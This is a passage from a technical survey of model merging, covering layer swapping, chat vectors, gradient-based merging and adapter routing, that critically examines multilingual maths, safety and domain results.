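| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

With default settings, layer swapping beat the English maths model by 2.9 points in Swahili and 2.6 in Telugu, but lost by 1.2 in Bengali and 4.2 in Japanese. Averaged over the four languages, the two are tied with default settings, and layer swapping is one point ahead with the best settings. The abstract reports a 10% improvement over the individual models and other merges, but layer swapping's average gain over the maths model is far smaller, even with the best settings.

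The swap may have had little to contribute in Japanese because Llama already handled the language fairly well and the Japanese instruction training hardly improved the model on other tests. This fits the pattern for language adapters, which help most in languages the base model knows poorly.

For Swahili, the study also includes joint training on the maths and Swahili data, which averaged 32.1%, almost the same as layer swapping. The best swapped model reached 37.2% and the best jointly trained one 32.8%, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as evidence that layer swapping can reach higher scores. But they picked the best swapped model from nine pairs of models and several settings, and the best jointly trained one from only three runs. Someone without Swahili maths problems to test on couldn't pick out the best model, and would have more reason to care about the worst one, which scored 31.6%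 with joint training and 29.6% with layer swapping.

Averaging the three checkpoints of each kind before swapping layers between the two averages avoids having to choose a pair. This gave 32.8% in Swahili, 22.0% in Telugu, 40.4% in Bengali and 39.2% in Japanese, about one point better overall than a typical pair.

Merging whole models may still work, although averaging and TIES did no better than the maths model in Swahili. *Model Merging* (2026) merged an English maths model with versions of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on other languages, using an evolutionary search to find the merging coefficients. The merged models beat both of their source models by 10% to 20% on translated maths problems, whereas standard merges often did worse than the source models. But the search needs labelled maths problems to score the candidate merges.

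### Smaller gains across four models

Bandarkar and Peng tested layer swapping more widely in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*. They used Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Aya Expanse and Falcon 3, all with seven or eight billion weights, and trained on up to 80,000 examples per dataset. The target languages were Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

They also tried simultaneous training of both parts in one network. Batches of maths problems, which update only the middle layers, alternate with batches of target-language examples, which update only the outer layers. Each part can adapt to changes in the other, which layer swapping doesn't allow.

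The first four columns of results are for full fine-tuning, averaged over the four models.

| MGSM accuracy (%) | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu | Average | Average with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 23.5 | 25.6 | 7.9 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| English maths only | 25.2 | 26.1 | 7.4 | 19.6 | 18.9 |
| Target language only | 24.8 | 28.3 | 7.9 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| Joint training | 25.1 | 27.9 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 19.7 |
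| Simultaneous training | 25.9 | 27.9 | 9.3 | 21.0 | 20.4 |
| Layer swapping, unused layers frozen | 25.1 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| Layer swapping | 26.7 | 28.7 | 9.2 | 21.5 | 20.8 |

Layer swapping had the highest average score with both kinds of fine-tuning, 1.1 points above joint training each time. It beat joint training in every language. In Bengali with full fine-tuning, however, it beat training on Bengali alone by only 0.4 points, or one question in 250.

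Maths training raised English accuracy from 56% to 66% in the first study, but only from 78.4% to 81.3% in the follow-up, which started from instruction-tuned models that had already seen a lot of maths. Bandarkar and Peng chose these models because developers would normally start from them, and they acknowledge that this left little room for improvement.

The averages also combine very different scores from individual models. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 52.0% in Swahili, while the other three models scored between 10.8% and 14.4%. These four scores average 22.5%, not the 23.5% in the main results, so the gain over the base models may be slightly larger than reported. In Telugu, Aya started at 3.2%, which is eight correct answers out of 250.

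A language-trained model's scores on reading and general knowledge predicted the merged result better than its maths score in the target language did. For the maths model, the English maths score was the better predictor. Both checkpoints can therefore be chosen without maths problems in the target language.

### Discarding layers after training

In layer swapping, the merged model discards half of the layers that its constituents train. The follow-up study found that training those layers anyway gave better results than freezing them from the start. With full fine-tuning, training every layer scored 21.5%, compared with 20.4% for freezing. With LoRA, the scores were 20.8% and 20.0%. The first study had predicted that freezing would do better, because the remaining layers would learn to work with the ones they ended up beside.

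Bandarkar and Peng examined the effect separately by training the four models on English maths and testing them in English. They either froze part of the network during training or trained all of it and then reset that part to its original weights. Either way, only the rest of the final model had maths training.

| Part left without maths training | Frozen from the start (%) | Trained, then reset (%) |
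|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| First 6 and last 2 layers, and all attention weights | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| First 8 and last 4 layers | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| First 6 and last 2 layers | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| None | 80.1 | 80.1 |

The paper gives the first row the same label as the third but calls it the inverse, so the first row presumably refers to the middle layers. These are the least suitable layers to freeze or reset, because doing so removes the maths training where it matters most. Freezing them during training gave no improvement over the base models, which scored 78.4%, while training and then resetting them preserved a small gain.

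Resetting was better in three cases and equal in the other. The largest difference, 0.7 points, is seven more correct answers out of 1,000 across the four models, so this test alone would be weak evidence. The results in the target languages are more convincing, because training all the layers gave better results in all three languages with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

Bandarkar and Peng suggest that extra weights make it easier for training to find a good solution, even if the final model doesn't need them. They compare this to pruning a trained network, which works better than training a network that was pruned from the start. A simpler explanation is that the frozen models needed more time. Bandarkar and Peng noticed that models with fewer trainable weights learned more slowly, and every model went through the data only once. Training the frozen models for longer would help distinguish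 between the two explanations.

The same results weaken the explanation that layer swapping succeeds because separate training is better than coordinated training. Simultaneous training may have the same handicap, since it freezes half the network at every step. Coordination itself seems to help. In runs with Qwen2.5 in Swahili, switching between the datasets after every step raised accuracy by 3.2 points, while switching only after 1,171 steps, roughly a full pass through one dataset, lowered it by 1.2 points.

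### How much weight a one-point lead can bear

A lead of 1.1 points over joint training is about three questions per test of 250. At 20% accuracy, a single score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Averaging over the 12 combinations of model and language would reduce this to about 0.7 if the scores were independent, but all 12 use translations of the same 250 problems. However, every method was tested on those same problems, so differences between methods are more reliable than individual scores.

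Bandarkar and Peng used a Friedman test, which ranks the methods within each combination and checks whether the rankings differ more than expected by chance. The difference was significant at the 5% level, which means the methods weren't all equivalent but doesn't show that layer swapping in particular beats joint training.

The choice of layers is a bigger concern. The researchers tried three ways of dividing the network and reported the highest score in each setting. Joint training doesn't divide the network, so its score wasn't picked from several in this way. The best of three equally good options scores, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above their true level. If chance gave the three divisions' scores a standard deviation of 1.3 points, or about three questions, picking the best would on average produce the whole 1.1-point lead.

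The follow-up doesn't show how much results varied across its three choices of layers, but another study suggests that the choice can matter a lot. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) swapped layers between a Bengali model and an English safety model, and accuracy on Bengali MGSM ranged from 42.8% to 52.0% across nine choices of layers. Those nine choices differed from one another more than the follow-up's three did, so this range probably overstates the variation in the follow-up.

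The score for the frozen version of layer swapping was also the best of three divisions, yet it was the same as the score for joint training with full fine-tuning, so choosing the best division doesn't guarantee a lead. This and the consistent direction of the results make a small real benefit likely, but a fair estimate of its size would require choosing the division on other languages first.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* found translation errors in the MGSM test and faults in how common scoring programs extract answers. Extraction is especially error-prone in Bengali because models sometimes write Bengali numerals, which a program may fail to read. Correcting the questions and improving extraction raised the Bengali score of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 45.2% to 91.2%, mostly by fixing the numeral problem. A merge that only made a model use Western digits more often could therefore appear to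 improve its maths.

Accuracy of around 20% is also very low by current standards. On the corrected test, Gemma 3 12B scored 85.2% in Swahili and 90.4% in Telugu. It has only about 50% more weights than the models in the follow-up, so a newer base model can improve accuracy far more than any of these merges did.

Neither layer-swapping study compares its results with translating the problems into English, although *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* had already tested that approach on MGSM with Google Translate. The base models in the follow-up scored 78.4% in English. Even if bad translations made two-thirds of their correct answers wrong, they would still score about 26%, more than layer swapping achieved. A swapped model can read and answer in Swahili without a translator, but translation would probably be much more accurate.

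### Longer reasoning, code and safety

Translation can also supply training data for the target pair, which is then no longer unseen. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, machine-translated nearly half a million English examples with long written reasoning into each of five languages and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on each set. On the corrected MGSM, the Swahili model scored 93.2%, while a model trained only on the English examples scored 35.9% in Swahili. Translating each billion tokens took about 750 hours on an H100 processor.

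The researchers then improved these models further with layer swapping, replacing ten middle layers of each 36-layer model (eight for Chinese) with those of the English model. This tests whether the division into outer and middle layers still works on harder tasks, though not on unseen pairs, because the models had already learned to reason in the target languages. The table gives average accuracy over tests of school maths, competition maths, science, general knowledge and code. The models in the last column learned from questions in the target language but reasoned in English.

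| | Reasons in target language | With English middle layers | Reasons in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

Layer swapping raised the average score across the five languages by 2.9 points on school maths, 2.7 on competition maths and 2.6 on code, but by only 1.3 on general knowledge and 0.7 on science. The swapped models still reasoned in the target language almost all the time.

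Lasbordes and colleagues chose which layers to replace using French test scores, so the French gain may be somewhat inflated. Replacing the same layers produced gains about as large in German, Spanish and Swahili, which is good evidence that the choice can carry over between languages. It didn't carry over to Chinese, where replacing all ten layers made about 60% of the reasoning switch to English.

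In a control experiment, the replacement layers came from the Chinese or German model instead of the English one, and the French score stayed at about 72%. The gain therefore didn't come simply from mixing two separately trained models, which supports the idea that the English layers contributed something specific.

Safety training matches the original problem more closely. Shin and Hwang's English safety model learned to refuse harmful requests, and their language-trained models learned general instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. Putting the outer layers of a language-trained model around the middle layers of the safety model should give safer answers in that language. The table shows the share of answers to harmful prompts that an automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, rated unsafe, averaged over the four languages.

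| Unsafe answers (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Target language only | 37.8 | 32.3 |
| English safety only | 16.0 | 21.6 |
| Joint training | 26.0 | 25.8 |
| Layer swapping | 21.2 | 21.5 |

With both base models, layer swapping produced safer models than joint training. But the English safety model was safer still with Llama and equally safe with Qwen, so a user who cared only about safety wouldn't need the merge. Any advantage of merging would have to be better command of the language. In a reading test, the swapped Llama models scored 56.3% and the safety model 54.2%. With Qwen, the scores were 70.1% and 70.3%.

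The safety ratings are also less reliable in the weaker languages. On samples of 50 prompts, Qwen3Guard agreed with human reviewers every time in Korean but only 70% of the time in Swahili. Qwen3Guard rated 14.9% of the swapped Llama model's Swahili answers unsafe, while a second judge, based on Gemma 3, rated 40.8% unsafe.

Shin and Hwang found that safety training in Llama changed the middle layers most and Korean training the outer ones, as the method assumes. The pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili, and in Qwen3. They therefore tried choosing layers automatically by comparing how much each kind of training had changed them. In Llama, this lowered the share of unsafe answers from 21.2% to 18.7% by Qwen3Guard's ratings, but only from 31.5% to 31.4% by the other judge's. In Qwen3, the share stayed the same by Qwen3Guard's ratings and fell from 40.0% to 38.1% by the other judge's.

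## Adding instruction following or reasoning to a language or domain model

Companies often release an open model in two versions. The base version has only learned to predict text, most of it English. The chat version has also learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, often with the help of human ratings that few other groups could afford to collect. Someone who has trained the base version further on Chinese text can subtract the original base model's weights from the chat model's and add the difference to the weights of their own model.

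Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, introduced this recipe and named it after the difference between the two versions:

θ(new) = θ(Chinese text) + [θ(chat) − θ₀]

The Chinese model is θ₀ plus a task vector for Chinese text, so this is task arithmetic in a separate-factor design, with both vectors added at full strength. The same subtraction works for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. The second constituent can also be a model specialized in medicine or finance instead of a language.

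Training the Chinese model takes the most compute, but a team only has to do it once. When the company releases a better chat version of the same base model, the team can reuse its Chinese model and repeat only the subtraction.

### Chat vectors in Chinese

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, and also used the public model Chinese-LLaMA 13B. They compared adding the chat vector with the usual next step, fine-tuning on Chinese instructions. They fine-tuned their own model on about 80,000 prompts and answers generated by GPT-4, plus some translation and summarisation data. GPT-4 then scored each model's answers to 80 questions from 0 to 10, and a language detector checked how many answers were in Chinese.

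| Step after training on Chinese text | Score | In Chinese, general questions (%) | In Chinese, safety questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Huang and colleagues' model* | | | |
| Chinese instructions | 6.13 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Chat vector | 7.03 | 92.5 | 62.6 |
| Both | 7.37 | 98.8 | 100 |
| *Chinese-LLaMA* | | | |
| Chinese instructions | 7.58 | 100 | 100 |
| Chat vector | 7.07 | 65.0 | 20.9 |
| Both | 7.86 | 66.3 | 48.1 |
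| Half the chat vector | 4.61 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Chinese instructions and half the chat vector | 7.89 | 100 | 100 |

Adding the chat vector worked better than fine-tuning on Chinese instructions for one model and worse for the other. In a separate test with 7B models, the merged model scored 6.58 on the Chinese questions, compared with 5.23 for Llama 2's chat model, the source of the vector. The merged model also kept most of its English ability, scoring 7.04 in English, while the model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions fell to 1.64.

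The biggest benefit was in safety. After fine-tuning on Chinese instructions, Huang and colleagues' 13B model gave unsafe answers to 66% of prompts involving insults and 37.5% of those involving crime, compared with 13.5% and 8% when they used the chat vector instead. The instruction data came from GPT-4 and news, whereas Llama 2's chat training included a lot of work on refusals, and the refusal behavior carried over into Chinese.

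But the merged models often answered in English. Chinese-LLaMA with the chat vector answered only about a fifth of the safety questions in Chinese. Its score of 7.07 barely reflects this problem, even though about a third of the scored answers were in the wrong language. Halving the chat vector almost completely fixed the language, but the score fell to 4.61 and the share of unsafe answers to insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%.

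Combining half the vector with training on Chinese instructions gave good results on every measure, but it means that chatting in Chinese is no longer an unseen combination.

Huang and colleagues also used school and professional exam questions in Traditional Chinese to check whether the merge damaged the model's knowledge. Accuracy was 25.9% before adding the vector and 26.9% after. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so even before the merge the model showed hardly any knowledge that the test could have found damaged.

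The recipe also worked on a Korean version of Llama 2, which scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 after Korean fine-tuning, and answered every general question in Korean. With Breeze, a Chinese version of Mistral 7B, the researchers had to leave out the word embeddings and output layer because the two models' vocabularies differed in size. They also halved the vector. The merged model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version.

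Other work uses labelled target data after the merge. *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging* (2025) trains a multilingual model further on unlabelled text that mixes two languages, such as Hindi and English. It then merges the result with the original model and fine-tunes the merged model on labelled mixed text for sentiment or hate speech. This improved F1 by about one to two points over the same procedure without the merge. Merging provides a better starting point for fine-tuning here, but the final model is still trained on labels for the target task and language mix.

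### Four languages of Spain

In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) tested the recipe with newer models in Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on about 3.5 billion tokens of each language, with a little English to limit forgetting, and merged the resulting models with the companies' instruction-tuned versions.

Their main results come from a weighted average of the two models, apparently with equal weights. The table compares this method with task arithmetic. Each score is an average over the four languages, each of which has its own merged model. The first column covers multiple-choice tests of reading, knowledge and grammar. The last column shows scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as including a keyword or avoiding commas.

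| | Multiple choice (%) | Translation (BLEU) | Instructions obeyed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59.8 | 22.0 | 53.7 |
| Averaging | 63.8 | 24.6 | 46.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.6 | 24.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 8B Instruct | 56.0 | 19.7 | 71.3 |
| Averaging | 60.8 | 23.0 | 58.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 58.7 | 24.4 | 72.7 |

Merging improved the models' command of the languages, but averaging made them worse at following instructions. An equal average keeps only half of what instruction tuning changed, which may be why task arithmetic did so much better than averaging with Qwen3. That can't be the whole explanation, because task arithmetic did no better overall with Llama. It scored higher than averaging in Basque (50.7% compared with 40.0%) but lower in Galician (35.0% compared with 47.9%).

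The gains were largest in Basque, the models' weakest language. With Llama, averaging raised multiple-choice accuracy by 9.1 points in Basque but only 0.7 in Spanish. The share of instructions followed in Spanish fell from 63.8% to 50.1%, so the unmerged instruction-tuned model is the better choice for a Spanish assistant.

For Basque, Valero and colleagues also compared the merges with joint training, which teaches the language and instruction following in a single phase.

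| Llama 3.1 8B in Basque | Multiple choice (%) | Translation into Basque (BLEU) | Instructions obeyed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 49.3 | 7.2 | 40.2 |
| Joint training | 61.8 | 15.0 | 46.8 |
| Averaging | 58.4 | 12.3 | 40.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 61.5 | 13.6 | 50.7 |

Joint training clearly beat averaging. Task arithmetic came close to joint training on the first two measures and beat it on the third, though choosing the best of several merging methods after seeing the scores biases the comparison towards merging. In multiple-choice tests in the other three languages, the averaged Basque model scored about three points higher than the jointly trained one, so merging preserved more of what the model already knew. There was no such comparison for Galician, Catalan or Spanish.

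Merging all four language models with the instruction-tuned one produced a single multilingual model, but it was much weaker in Basque. The gain on Llama's multiple-choice tests shrank from 9.1 points to 2.4, about what one would expect if each language model's change had a quarter of the weight.

Multiple-choice scores alone are not enough to evaluate a merged model. Valero and colleagues combined TIES with Breadcrumbs, a method that discards both the smallest and the largest weight changes. With Llama in Galician, the merged model scored 61.2% on multiple choice, slightly better than the original model. But it could no longer write usable Galician, and scored only 0.2 on translation, where the other merges scored about 28.

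Valero and colleagues left out IFEval's instructions about which language to answer in, because these differed between the translated versions of the test. The scores therefore don't directly measure whether the merged models understood questions but replied in English, the problem Huang and colleagues found.

### Reasoning in the language of the question

This problem can be harder to notice with reasoning models. A model can receive a question in Bengali, reason in English, and give the right answer in Bengali. Someone who reads only Bengali can't check the reasoning, and the internal translation may lose details of the question.

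Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, looked for the best way to teach a model to reason in the user's language. They used Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights from the company Cohere. Their training data included about 1.7 million English reasoning examples and up to 5,000 translated examples in each of ten languages. They compared three strategies with the same training budget:

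- Mixing trains one model on English and all ten languages at once.
- Sequential training teaches English reasoning first and the other languages afterwards.
- Merging averages five regional models. Each learned from English and two other languages, such as Japanese and Korean or Swahili and Zulu.

Merging had the best overall task accuracy, a few points above mixing, but the merged model usually reasoned in English. The table shows how often the mixed and merged models reasoned mainly in the language of the question, for languages in their training data.

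| Reasoning in the language of the question (%) | School maths (MGSM) | Following instructions (Marco-Bench-MIF) | Everyday physical reasoning (GlobalPIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 99 | 95 | 100 |
| Merging | 59 | 17 | 49 |

Mofakhami and colleagues describe the merged model as reasoning entirely in English, but this overstates the result, since it still reasoned in the right language on most of the maths problems. However, these are held-in pairs of task and language. For example, one of the five models had learned to reason in Japanese, and averaging it with the others largely removed that skill.

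Splitting task vectors into shared and model-specific parts suggests why. All five regional models learned to reason in English, so averaging keeps this shared part at full strength. Only one learned to reason in Japanese, so averaging cuts that part to a fifth. The merged model would then keep its ability to solve problems but lose much of its tendency to reason in the user's language.

If this is right, a stronger merge might restore some of the habit, but Mofakhami and colleagues tried only a plain average. Lasbordes and colleagues' layer-swapped models mostly avoided this problem, perhaps because they kept their outer layers whole.

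The sequentially trained model, by contrast, most often used the question's language when that language was missing from the reasoning data, but it was less accurate because it forgot some of its English reasoning. When it used the wrong language, it sometimes chose another one from its recent training, whereas the mixed model used English. Mixing was the best compromise, and on maths in languages without reasoning data it beat both alternatives on accuracy and on using the question's language.

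Accuracy scores don't measure these differences because they depend only on the final answer. On MGSM the answer is a number, which is usually the same in every language, and on GlobalPIQA the model only chooses between two options. Mofakhami and colleagues trained one version of their final model on reasoning in 45 languages and another on the same data with all the reasoning in English. Outside English, the two scored 70.7% and 72.3% on GlobalPIQA, but the first reasoned in the language of the question 98.3% of the time and the second only 28.4%.

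Reasoning in the user's language lowered scores on hard problems. On the non-English part of PolyMath, a set of more advanced maths problems, the version that reasoned in 45 languages scored 11.1%, while the version that reasoned in English scored 18.6%.

The study also reports a success for joint training on unseen pairs. On maths questions in languages with no reasoning data, models trained on English and one other language reasoned in the language of the question 14% of the time. This rose to 35% with two other languages and 60% with all ten, while accuracy stayed about the same.

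Ordinary instructions and answers, without written reasoning, helped even more. They are much cheaper to collect, and the researchers had them in 67 languages. In another experiment, the researchers raised their share of the training data from zero to 10% and tested the model on maths in languages without reasoning data. The model reasoned in the right language 89% of the time, up from 46%, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. It had learned to reason in some languages and answer directly in others, and it could then reason in the second group without any merging.

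### A case where merging beat mixed data

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), Aakanksha and colleagues, also at Cohere, sought to make a multilingual model both safe and generally useful. Merging models trained separately for the two goals beat training one model on mixed data, by up to 8% in general quality and 10% in safety. Merging models each trained on one language also beat training on mixed data, with a 4% gain in general quality and 7% less harm.

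The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Mofakhami and colleagues also found that merging gave the best task scores. In their experiment, merging damaged the language of the written reasoning, while Aakanksha and colleagues judged only finished answers.

The behaviours being merged also differ. Refusing a harmful request is much the same in Hindi as in French, so models trained in different languages may change the weights in similar ways, and averaging would preserve the changes they share. Reasoning, however, requires the model to write different things in Korean than in Zulu. Neither study shows that merging can reach an unseen pair, since both had training data for the combinations they merged.

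### Reasoning models merged with specialists

In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models specialised in safety, medicine or finance. They were trying to combine, for example, medical knowledge with the problem-solving ability of a reasoning model, without training on medical reasoning.

Ordinary merges often performed very badly. The table shows the finance results for models based on Qwen2.5 7B. The first two tests are school maths and competition maths. AIME is a harder competition with 30 problems. ConvFinQA tests calculations from financial reports, and OpenFinData has multiple-choice questions about finance.

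| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | ConvFinQA | OpenFinData |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance model | 69.4 | 55.8 | 6.7 | 50.4 | 36.9 |
| Reasoning model | 87.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 | 36.5 | 59.5 |
| Averaging | 69.3 | 71.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 51.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 56.9 | 45.2 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 48.1 |
| TIES | 1.7 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 18.9 | 28.8 |
| DARE | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 4.0 |
| ReasonAny | 82.0 | 80.6 | 33.3 | 55.9 | 52.7 |

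Merging with TIES or DARE destroyed most of the model's ability to do maths, and all four ordinary merges did worse than the finance model on ConvFinQA.

ReasonAny keeps only a small part of each constituent's changes. It chooses them using gradients, which measure how much a model's error responds to a small change in each weight:

1. Run the reasoning model on 100 reasoning examples and the specialist on 100 examples from its field, and record the size of the gradient for every weight.
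2. Select the 5% of weights with the smallest gradients in the reasoning model and the 5% with the largest gradients in the specialist.
3. Drop any weight that appears in both selections.
4. Add the remaining changes to the base model at full strength.

At most 10% of the weights therefore differ from the base model, and no weight receives changes from both constituents.

Merging methods usually treat weights with large gradients as the important ones, so choosing the smallest gradients for reasoning is surprising. Yang and colleagues tested this choice by adding only some of the reasoning model's weight changes to the base model. Qwen2.5 7B scored 83.2% on GSM8K with the 10% of changes that had the smallest gradients, but collapsed with those that had the largest.

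This doesn't prove that reasoning ability lies in the low-gradient weights. The base model already scores about 85% on GSM8K, according to Qwen's technical report, so the low-gradient changes may only have done little harm. AIME is a better test because the base model has more to learn. In the finance merge, ReasonAny solved 10 of the 30 problems, compared with 2 for the finance model and 18 for the reasoning model, so some of the reasoning ability carried over but much of it did not.

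ConvFinQA comes closest to an unseen pair, because it requires both financial knowledge and several steps of calculation. ReasonAny outperformed both of the models it merged, scoring 5.5 points higher than the finance model and 19.3 higher than the reasoning model. With the Llama versions, however, it scored 50.4%, below the finance model's 56.8%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the Qwen merge scored 48.0%, compared with 30.2% for the reasoning model and 54.5% for the medical model.

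In the safety merge, ReasonAny kept nearly all of the safety model's resistance to attack. On HarmBench, attackers got harmful answers 8% of the time from both the merged model and the safety model, compared with 46% from the reasoning model. TIES and DARE produced mostly gibberish, which the automatic judge didn't count as harmful, so their rates were even lower, at 2% and 0%. Both scored below 1% on GSM8K, yet they matched ReasonAny on SafeChain, a test of whether written reasoning is safe.

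### How far to trust the ReasonAny results

Several of the published numbers look wrong. With Qwen2.5 7B, the safety merges and the medical merges have almost all the same GSM8K scores, although their constituent models were different. Both score 50.42% with averaging and 62.17% with task arithmetic. With Llama, even the safety model and the medical model have the same scores on several tests. ReasonAny's harmfulness score in the Qwen safety merge is 1.19 in one table and 0.84 in another. The finance results have fewer repeated numbers, so they are probably more reliable.

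The comparison also favours ReasonAny. Yang and colleagues tried different settings for their own method on some of the tests they report, but used fixed settings for the other methods. Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE ran at a strength of 0.3, while ReasonAny ran at 1. One of the two medical tests, PubMedQA, comes from the same dataset that ReasonAny used to choose weights. The comparison also doesn't include a jointly trained model.

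A mismatch between base models may explain some of the worst failures. DeepSeek built its 7B reasoning model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen with a lot of extra maths training, according to its documentation. Yang and colleagues subtracted the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B instead, so their vector includes the differences between the two Qwen models as well as the effect of learning to reason.

DeepSeek's larger reasoning models don't have this mismatch, and ordinary merges of them didn't collapse. But merges of large models can still fail. When Yang and colleagues averaged the 32B safety model with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, the result scored only 28.3% on GSM8K, while the two original models scored 83.0% and 95.4%.

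With DeepSeek's 32B model, the ordinary merges averaged between 65.4% and 69.2% over nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, about the same as the safety model's 68.3%. They kept the safety model's general ability but gained almost nothing from the reasoning model, which averaged 82.5%. ReasonAny averaged 78.5% and solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems, while the best ordinary merge solved 10. ReasonAny therefore has an advantage even when the other methods don't fail, but estimating its size fairly would require tuning the other methods' strength as well.

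## Choosing and weighting adapters for each input

A fixed merge gives each adapter the same influence on every input. Routing lets that influence vary while the model runs. In a layer with n LoRA adapters, the output for an input x is:

W₀x + w₁B₁A₁x + … + wₙBₙAₙx

A fixed merge uses the same weights w₁ to wₙ for every input. A router can instead choose the weights for each input, or for each token in each layer.

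Suppose a model has to summarise a German text in English, and it has one adapter trained on ordinary German text and another trained on summaries of English articles. If a router picks only the German adapter, the model may understand the text but hasn't learned to summarise, and if it picks only the summary adapter, the model may misread the German. Giving each adapter a weight of 0.5 keeps some of both abilities. A router that sets the weights token by token could go further, favouring the German adapter while the model reads and the summary adapter while it writes.

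Routing may still fail, because neither adapter was trained to work with the other and the router has to identify when each is useful. It also requires keeping all the adapters in memory and doing extra computation for every token.

### Three ways to set the weights

*LoraHub* (2023) uses a few labelled examples of a new task to search for one weight per adapter. It combines the adapters with trial weights, measures how well the merged model does on the examples, adjusts the weights and repeats, then keeps the best weights. It uses these weights for every input, so it adapts to the task rather than to each input. For an unseen combination of task and language or domain, the search also needs labelled examples, which merging was meant to make unnecessary.

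PHATGOOSE needs no examples of the new task. Muqeeth, Liu and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization*, add a short training step for each adapter. After training an adapter, its owner freezes it and trains a gate, a vector v that controls how strongly the adapter acts:

W₀x + BAx · σ(v · x)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The gate learns to open for inputs on which the adapter helps with its own task. The researchers trained each adapter for 1,000 steps and its gate for another 100 on the same data.

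When the model runs, PHATGOOSE compares each token with all the gates in a layer, after putting both on a common scale. It uses the two adapters whose gates match best and gives the better match more weight. Owners can keep their training data private, but *A Survey on Model MoErging* (2024) notes that they have to change their training procedure slightly. The change is needed because an ordinary adapter, such as one downloaded from the internet, has no gate.

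Arrow avoids this problem by working out the routing from the adapter's own weights. Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*. For each adapter, Arrow finds the input direction that the adapter changes most:

vᵢ = the vector v of length 1 that makes ‖BᵢAᵢv‖ largest

This is the first right singular vector of BᵢAᵢ. The adapter's score for a token x is sᵢ = |vᵢ · x|. Arrow uses the absolute value because v and −v are equally valid answers. It keeps the k adapters with the highest scores and gives each of them the weight:

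wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over the k adapters kept)

The calculation is simple when the rank is 1, because A is then a single row and vᵢ is that row scaled to length 1. The table shows three such adapters and two tokens, with k = 2.

| Adapter | A | Direction | Score for token (1, 2) | Weight | Score for token (2, −1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German text | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0 |
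| Summaries | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.73 |
| Maths | (0, −5) | (0, −1) | 2.0 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.27 |

The model uses the German adapter for the first token but not the second. It also gives the maths adapter a substantial weight for both tokens, although the example involves no maths. Arrow is based on the assumption that an adapter acts most strongly on inputs from its own task. Ostapenko and colleagues found evidence for this, but an adapter's strongest direction could also be one that many tasks share.

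### Results on unseen tasks

Muqeeth and colleagues tested PHATGOOSE on a T5 model with three billion weights, using two collections of adapters, one of 36 and one of 166. Each adapter was trained on a different dataset. They evaluated the method on the tasks usually held out when training T0, a jointly trained version of T5, and on two selections of tasks from BIG-bench, a large, varied collection. The retrieval method in the table picks the adapter whose training data contains the example most similar to the input.

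| Score on unseen tasks | T0 tasks, 36 adapters | BIG-bench Hard, 36 | BIG-bench Lite, 36 | BIG-bench Hard, 166 | BIG-bench Lite, 166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 50.0 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| Averaging | 45.4 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| Arrow | 55.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 30.6 | 29.6 |
| PHATGOOSE | 56.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| Joint training | 51.6 | 34.9 | 36.6 | – | – |
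| Best adapter for each dataset | 57.2 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 |

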